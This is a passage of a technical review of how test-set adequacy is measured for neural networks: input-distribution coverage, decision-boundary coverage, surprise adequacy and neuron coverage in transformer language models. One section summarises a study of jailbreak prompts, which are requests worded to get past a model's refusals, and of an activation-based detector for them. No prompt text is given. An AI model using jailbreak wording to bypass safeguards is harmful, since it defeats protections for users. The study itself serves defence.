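Dola and colleagues report that IDC correlates positively with the number of error-revealing inputs in a test set. This is encouraging, although failing inputs are not the same as distinct faults. They also compared IDC with surprise adequacy, neuron coverage and the DeepGauge measures, using tests from three generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepTest) on three datasets. IDC was more sensitive than the other measures to differences between the tests.

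Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, likewise reports that IDC is more sensitive to feature diversity than competing measures. Greater sensitivity is useful only if the differences in features affect the network's performance. If a classifier recognizes large and small digits equally well, a measure that responds to digit size will rank test sets by a feature that has no effect on the classifier's errors.

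IDC requires the training inputs but not their labels or the network under test. The tester has to train a VAE and set up a detector, but can reuse both as long as the training data stay the same. A developer who retrains the network on the same data could keep every IDC score, but would need new activation traces to measure surprise. In ADEPT, the tool by Kao and colleagues, users must supply a trained VAE, so IDC takes more preparation than most of the tool's other measures.

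Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that IDC measures coverage more accurately because it counts only inputs that follow the training distribution. But valid inputs can differ from the training data. If the training data contain no crossed 7s, the detector may reject them, and nothing in training would lead the VAE to learn a feature for the crossbar. A test set without crossed 7s could therefore reach full IDC coverage.

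The detector can also accept invalid inputs as valid. For dSprites, Dola and colleagues set its threshold using digits, clothes, Japanese characters, blank images and random noise as examples of invalid inputs. These all differ greatly from the simple shapes in dSprites. A threshold that separates a shape from a shoe may not exclude a shape that a generator has slightly deformed, which is the harder case in practice.

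A VAE can also produce new tests. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) choose latent vectors that together cover the required combinations, then use a generative model to turn them into images. They can restrict the search to rare parts of the latent space, where they expect more errors. They report that their method produces tests with more diverse features than existing generators do, and is better at finding rare inputs that reveal faults.

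Dola's thesis reports that these tests reach 100% adequacy, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the method chooses its inputs to fill the combinations it counts. The finding about rare inputs that reveal faults is stronger evidence, since the method doesn't guarantee it. Someone still has to decide whether a generated digit is readable and what its correct label is.

### Distance from the decision boundary

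A decision boundary is where a network's prediction changes from one class to another. If a small change to an image of a 3 makes the network classify it as an 8, the image is close to the boundary between those classes. In ordinary software, testers often try values on both sides of a limit, such as passengers aged eleven and twelve in the ticket program. Boundary coverage applies the same idea to neural networks.

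Liu's team introduced deep boundary coverage with a method called DeepBoundary. As Kao and colleagues describe it, the method judges a test set by how its inputs are distributed at different distances from the decision boundary. Their tool, ADEPT, finds points on the boundary by bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval:

1. Take two images that the network assigns to different classes, such as a 3 and an 8.
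2. Blend them equally, and check how the network classifies the result.
3. If it reads the blend as a 3, replace the original 3 with the blend. If it reads it as an 8, replace the 8.
4. Repeat until the two images are closer together than a chosen threshold.

If the images start 10 units apart and the threshold is 0.01, the search takes ten steps. The network might also classify a blend of a 3 and an 8 as a 9, so a program needs a rule for blends that fall into a third class.

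ADEPT limits the number of boundary points it searches for between each pair of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so 100 points per pair means 4,500 searches. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, which would need almost 50 million searches. A tester with that many classes would have to search for only a few points on each boundary or leave out most of the pairs.

Bisection needs only the network's predictions, not its activation traces or the correct labels. Unlike geometric diversity and IDC, the score depends on the network under test, so it can change after retraining even if the test images stay the same. This dependence is an advantage if the aim is to find tests for a particular network.

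But inputs interpolated between two images have the same validity problem. The midpoint between a 3 and an 8 shows both digits faintly superimposed, which nobody would write by hand. A network can change its prediction anywhere along the line between two digits without misclassifying real handwriting, so we may learn little from a point on this line about the part of the boundary near real digits.

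A simple count of test images at different margins also measures closeness to the boundary, and it takes less computation than deep boundary coverage. The margin is the difference between a network's two highest probabilities, which is zero on the boundary and usually grows with distance from it. Deep boundary coverage would need to identify better test sets than this count does to justify the extra computation. Neither measure is likely to reveal errors that the network makes with high confidence.

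DSA also uses the gap between classes, but measures it between activation traces instead of searching for the boundary itself. ADEPT can calculate DSA and deep boundary coverage for the same test set, but Kao and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. The tool doesn't include geometric diversity, so a researcher would have to add it before comparing all three approaches with surprise.

In their survey of papers published up to April 2025, Guo and colleagues call for standardised evaluation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted groups of errors in random sets of ordinary images, while Dola and colleagues counted failing inputs in generated tests. A fair comparison would score the same equal-sized test sets with geometric diversity, IDC, boundary coverage and surprise. It would then count the distinct faults each set reveals, telling them apart by features that none of the measures uses.

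## Do these measures work for language models?

Neuron coverage can usually distinguish a varied set of texts from a repetitive one, but it predicts language models' errors poorly. Surprise adequacy predicted errors fairly well in text classification but badly in question answering. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of LSA, DSA or MDSA on a model that writes open-ended answers.

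### One trace for every token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each neuron produces an output for every token. A digit classifier's last hidden layer gives one activation trace per image, but a language model's gives 20 traces for a sentence of 20 tokens. The surprise formulas compare traces of equal length, so a tester has to reduce the 20 traces to one.

Averaging the tokens' traces is simple but can hide a strong response to a single word. If a neuron outputs 1 for a misspelt word and 0 for the other 19 tokens, its average is 0.05. A tester can instead pick particular tokens, though the right choice depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses the answer letter's token. For free answers about computer security, it averages the traces of tokens that name an entry in one of two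 standard catalogues. An answer that names no new entry has no trace, so the analysis leaves it out.

Open-ended answers also don't fall into classes. A classifier of film reviews chooses between two labels, but "What causes the tides?" has many acceptable answers. Without classes, DSA's second distance is undefined, and LSA and MDSA have to compare each input with all the training data at once. Treating each possible next token as a class would not help much, because tokens such as "big" and "large" can often follow the same text. Their training traces may be almost identical, which would make DSA's second distance tiny and its score very high even for familiar text.

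The training data are another obstacle. Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, as Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *LeCov*, and many developers don't publish their data.

### Surprise in the first text models

Seah Kim and Shin Yoo applied surprise adequacy to question answering in 2020. In *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (2021), Kim and Yoo extended the work to three tasks and nine models. They took the trace differently for each task:

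- A text classifier combines the whole text into one set of values before choosing a label, so they used those values as the trace.
- An entity tagger labels each token as part of a person, place, organisation or other name, so every token kept its own trace and counted as a separate input.
- A question-answering model marks the part of a paragraph that contains the answer. They joined the traces of the first and last tokens of the answer, which gives the same length for every answer but ignores the words in between.

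In the entity tagger, traces with the same label formed several groups, like the plain and crossed 7s in the earlier example. For instance, first names and surnames might form separate groups under the label for people. "Multimodal" here refers to these groups, not to a mixture of text and images.

Kim and Yoo therefore clustered the training traces before measuring surprise. Multimodal LSA (MLSA) describes the traces as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters, each with its own mean, covariance and weight:

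f(x) = w₁ × N₁(x) + … + w_K × N_K(x)

MLSA(x) = −log f(x)

N₁(x) is the density of the first cluster at the new input's trace, and w₁ is that cluster's weight. Multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) divides the traces into clusters with the k-means algorithm, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster only. For the 7s with outputs of 0, 1, 9 and 10, the two clusters have means of 0.5 and 9.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.71. An output of 5 scores 4.5 ÷ 0.71, or about 6.4, whereas ordinary MDSA gave it 0.

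To choose the number of clusters for k-means, they calculated a silhouette score for every trace:

silhouette = (B − A) ÷ the larger of A and B

A is the trace's average distance to the other traces in its cluster, and B is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. They kept the number of clusters that gave the highest average silhouette. For the 7 with an output of 0, A is 1 and B is 9.5, so its silhouette is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1.

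As in the 2018 experiments, Kim and Yoo added test inputs in order of surprise. On news articles and film reviews, accuracy fell as they added more surprising texts, for every ordinary variant of surprise. Entropy also worked well on these texts, so the experiment gives little reason to calculate surprise for a text classifier. On a third collection, where the classifier was only 44.6% accurate, both surprise and entropy did worse than two scores based on dropout. Kim and Yoo suspect that this model was badly trained, which would make its training traces an unreliable standard.

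Clustering helped more with entity tagging. For one tagger and label, ordinary LSA ranked the inputs in the wrong order, with higher accuracy on the more surprising ones. MLSA corrected this. DSA worked reliably without clustering, as its tolerance of split classes would suggest. Clustering is therefore most useful when DSA is too slow or there are no classes.

Question answering has no classes, but the gains there were small. For one model, questions with high LSA were more likely to get exactly the right answer than those with low LSA. For another model, MDSA made no difference. Clustering reduced both problems without solving them. Clustering can also make scores worse, as it did for MDSA on all six image test sets in Weiss and Tonella's comparison.

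### Neuron coverage in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. Guo and colleagues list applying coverage methods to new tasks and models as an open challenge.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this challenge using six transformers, including BERT and related models, GPT-2, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the models further on classification, translation and summarisation. They counted four sets of values in each block as neurons: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the attention module's final output, and the middle and final values of the feed-forward module. This gives BERT 5,376 neurons per block and 64,512 in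 total. They averaged each neuron's output over all input tokens.

A test of whether coverage responds to errors started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. It then added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which changed the model's prediction, or 5,000 versions with similar alterations that left the prediction unchanged. In one pair of questions, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the prediction, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not. Both enlarged sets have 10,000 texts, so a difference in their coverage can't be due to size.

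The table shows how many percentage points the harmless versions added to coverage, and then how many the adversarial versions added. Decoder models, such as Llama, write text one token at a time, and encoder models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once. T5 does both.

| Measure | Decoder | Encoder | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
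| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Almost all the increase came from adding altered texts, whether or not they caused errors. Ren and colleagues report an average extra gain from errors of 0.28% in one part of their paper and 0.32% in another, and the values in their results table give about 0.2 percentage points. Many of the differences are statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester choose between two test sets.

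The average hides one larger effect on decoder models, where adversarial texts raised NC at the high threshold more than twice as much as harmless ones did. This deserves a closer look because most current chatbots are decoder models. Averaging over tokens may also have weakened the results, since an attack that changes one word in 20 may cause a strong response at only a few tokens. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work study which tokens and layers to measure.

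Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with two repetitive sets, both made by slightly altering a small sample of the originals. One set also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. They expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller repetitive set lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. For the Llama classifiers, SNAC was 45.1% for the original texts, 36.4% for the larger repetitive set and 26.5% for the smaller one.

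The measures also responded to the mix of classes. In 30 of 33 comparisons, 2,500 texts from one class scored lowest, 5,000 from that class scored higher, and 5,000 from two classes scored highest. But a tester can count the predicted classes, and find near-copies with software that compares texts, without using activations. A harder test would compare sets that differ in ways a tester can't easily see.

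Coverage helped modestly as a guide for generating inputs. Starting from 1,000 texts, random changes such as replacing words with synonyms produced 1,589 adversarial examples among 10,000 new texts. Keeping texts that raised NC produced 1,604, and using NC, NBC and SNAC together produced 2,045, which is 29% more than random changes alone. Measuring coverage added about 265 seconds to the combined search, and a random search might have found more examples in that time. Ren and colleagues also counted failing texts, not distinct faults.

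### Coverage of prompts and long answers

Two earlier studies tested larger models without training them further for a particular task. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and replaced 500 of them with either jailbreak prompts or paraphrases of other prompts in the set. The table shows the relative change in NC, measured at the last token of the prompt.

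| Model | Paraphrases, attention | Jailbreaks, attention | Paraphrases, feed-forward | Jailbreaks, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | −2.2% | +5.0% | −7.6% | −1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −4.9% | +14.5% | −2.9% | +1.1% |
| Pythia-12B | −5.1% | +18.0% | −3.2% | −1.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | −4.0% | +5.2% | −0.6% | +0.5% |

In the attention layers, neuron coverage fell when the test set became more repetitive and rose when it included jailbreak prompts. In the feed-forward layers, jailbreak prompts hardly changed coverage, so a tester who measured only those layers would have missed the effect.

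The increase doesn't show that NC detects failures of a model's safety training. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no such training, yet NC rose more on Pythia than on any other model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates in the jailbreak prompts may explain the increase on these two models. They also used a different activation threshold for each model, from 0.1 for OPT to 50 for Gemma, so NC isn't comparable between models.

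They also built a detector that used activations to recognise jailbreak prompts, with an average accuracy of 93.61%. The detector is useful for filtering prompts, but it doesn't measure how thorough a test set is.

In *LeCov*, Xie and colleagues propose nine coverage measures computed over a model's whole answer. Four describe the outputs of the attention heads by their mean, variance and shape. Three count the neurons that are active for at least one token, among the most active for at least one token, and active for many tokens, respectively. The last two work like surprise coverage, but divide the range of the model's entropy or likelihood, rather than surprise, into intervals.

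A long answer can raise most of these scores because each extra token may cover another neuron or interval. Xie and colleagues rank prompts by coverage, so their ranking may partly favour long answers. A fair comparison would need answers of similar length.

The results for prioritising prompts are mixed. Each order's score is an average error, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, likelihood coverage scored 0.41, better than the best existing method at 0.51. With the same model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, likelihood coverage scored about 0.7, worse than random order at about 0.6.

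Coverage did better as a guide for generating prompts. Xie and colleagues report average success rates of 76% for Llama-2-7B and 49% for Vicuna, compared with 57% and 43% for the other methods. One of those methods kept new prompts at random, so comparing coverage with it is a fair test of the coverage signal. But some of the failures may come from badly formed questions, because some alterations delete or insert random words, which can leave a question without a correct answer. Others may be mistakes by the automatic judge that decided which answers were false or toxic.

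### Could surprise work on a generative model?

Zhou and colleagues ruled out all forms of surprise coverage, along with KMNC, NBC and SNAC, because running all the training data through a large model would take too long. Storing the activations for only 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, or 650 megabytes per prompt. Ren and colleagues did calculate KMNC, NBC and SNAC for a 7-billion-parameter model, on tasks with much smaller training sets. They left out surprise measures because they were studying measures based on the network's structure.

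Measuring surprise takes much less storage if a tester uses only one layer and one token from each text. A trace from a layer of 4,096 neurons takes about 16 kilobytes, so traces from 100,000 texts would take about 1.6 gigabytes. On image classifiers with enough training images per class, a 10% sample gave nearly the same MDSA ranking as the full data, so a sample may be enough for text too.

The harder problem is choosing which texts to sample. If the original training data are secret, a tester could use texts from later training or prompts that the model has handled well. The score would then measure how much a new prompt differs from those texts, not from everything the model has learned. A question about medieval law might get a high surprise score when compared with a company's customer-service prompts, even if the training data included thousands of books on the subject. Nobody seems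 to have tested whether such a score predicts wrong answers.

### Testing a model without seeing its activations

Many users can access a language model only through a website or paid service that returns text but no activations. Ren and colleagues had to use open models for this reason. The table shows which measures are possible with each level of access.

| What the tester can see | Measures that become possible |
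|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | Diversity of the prompts |
| Token probabilities | Entropy, likelihood and LeCov's two coverage measures based on them |
| Activations | NC, top-k neuron coverage, NLC and LeCov's other seven measures |
| Activations and a sample of training data | LSA, MDSA, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, and DSA if there are classes |

Token probabilities are harder to interpret than a classifier's confidence. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split the probability for its first token between "Paris" and "The", because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are both correct. The entropy is then high even though both answers state the same fact. A service may also return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which isn't enough to calculate entropy exactly.

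A tester of a closed model could run the prompts through an open model and calculate surprise or coverage there. This resembles geometric diversity, which uses features from a separate image network. The scores would describe the open model's response to the prompts, and no published study appears to have tested whether they predict errors in a closed model.

Activations may add less to the visible text than testers expect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer will be correct. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, before the model had stated its answer, and had a ROC-AUC of about 0.76. A separate language model, trained to make the same prediction from the visible text alone, reached 0.77. The activations still helped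 distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Both predictors needed labelled answers for training, but measuring surprise does not require them. Still, the result suggests that a tester who can get some labels for a closed model's answers could train a predictor on those answers and lose little by not seeing the model's activations.
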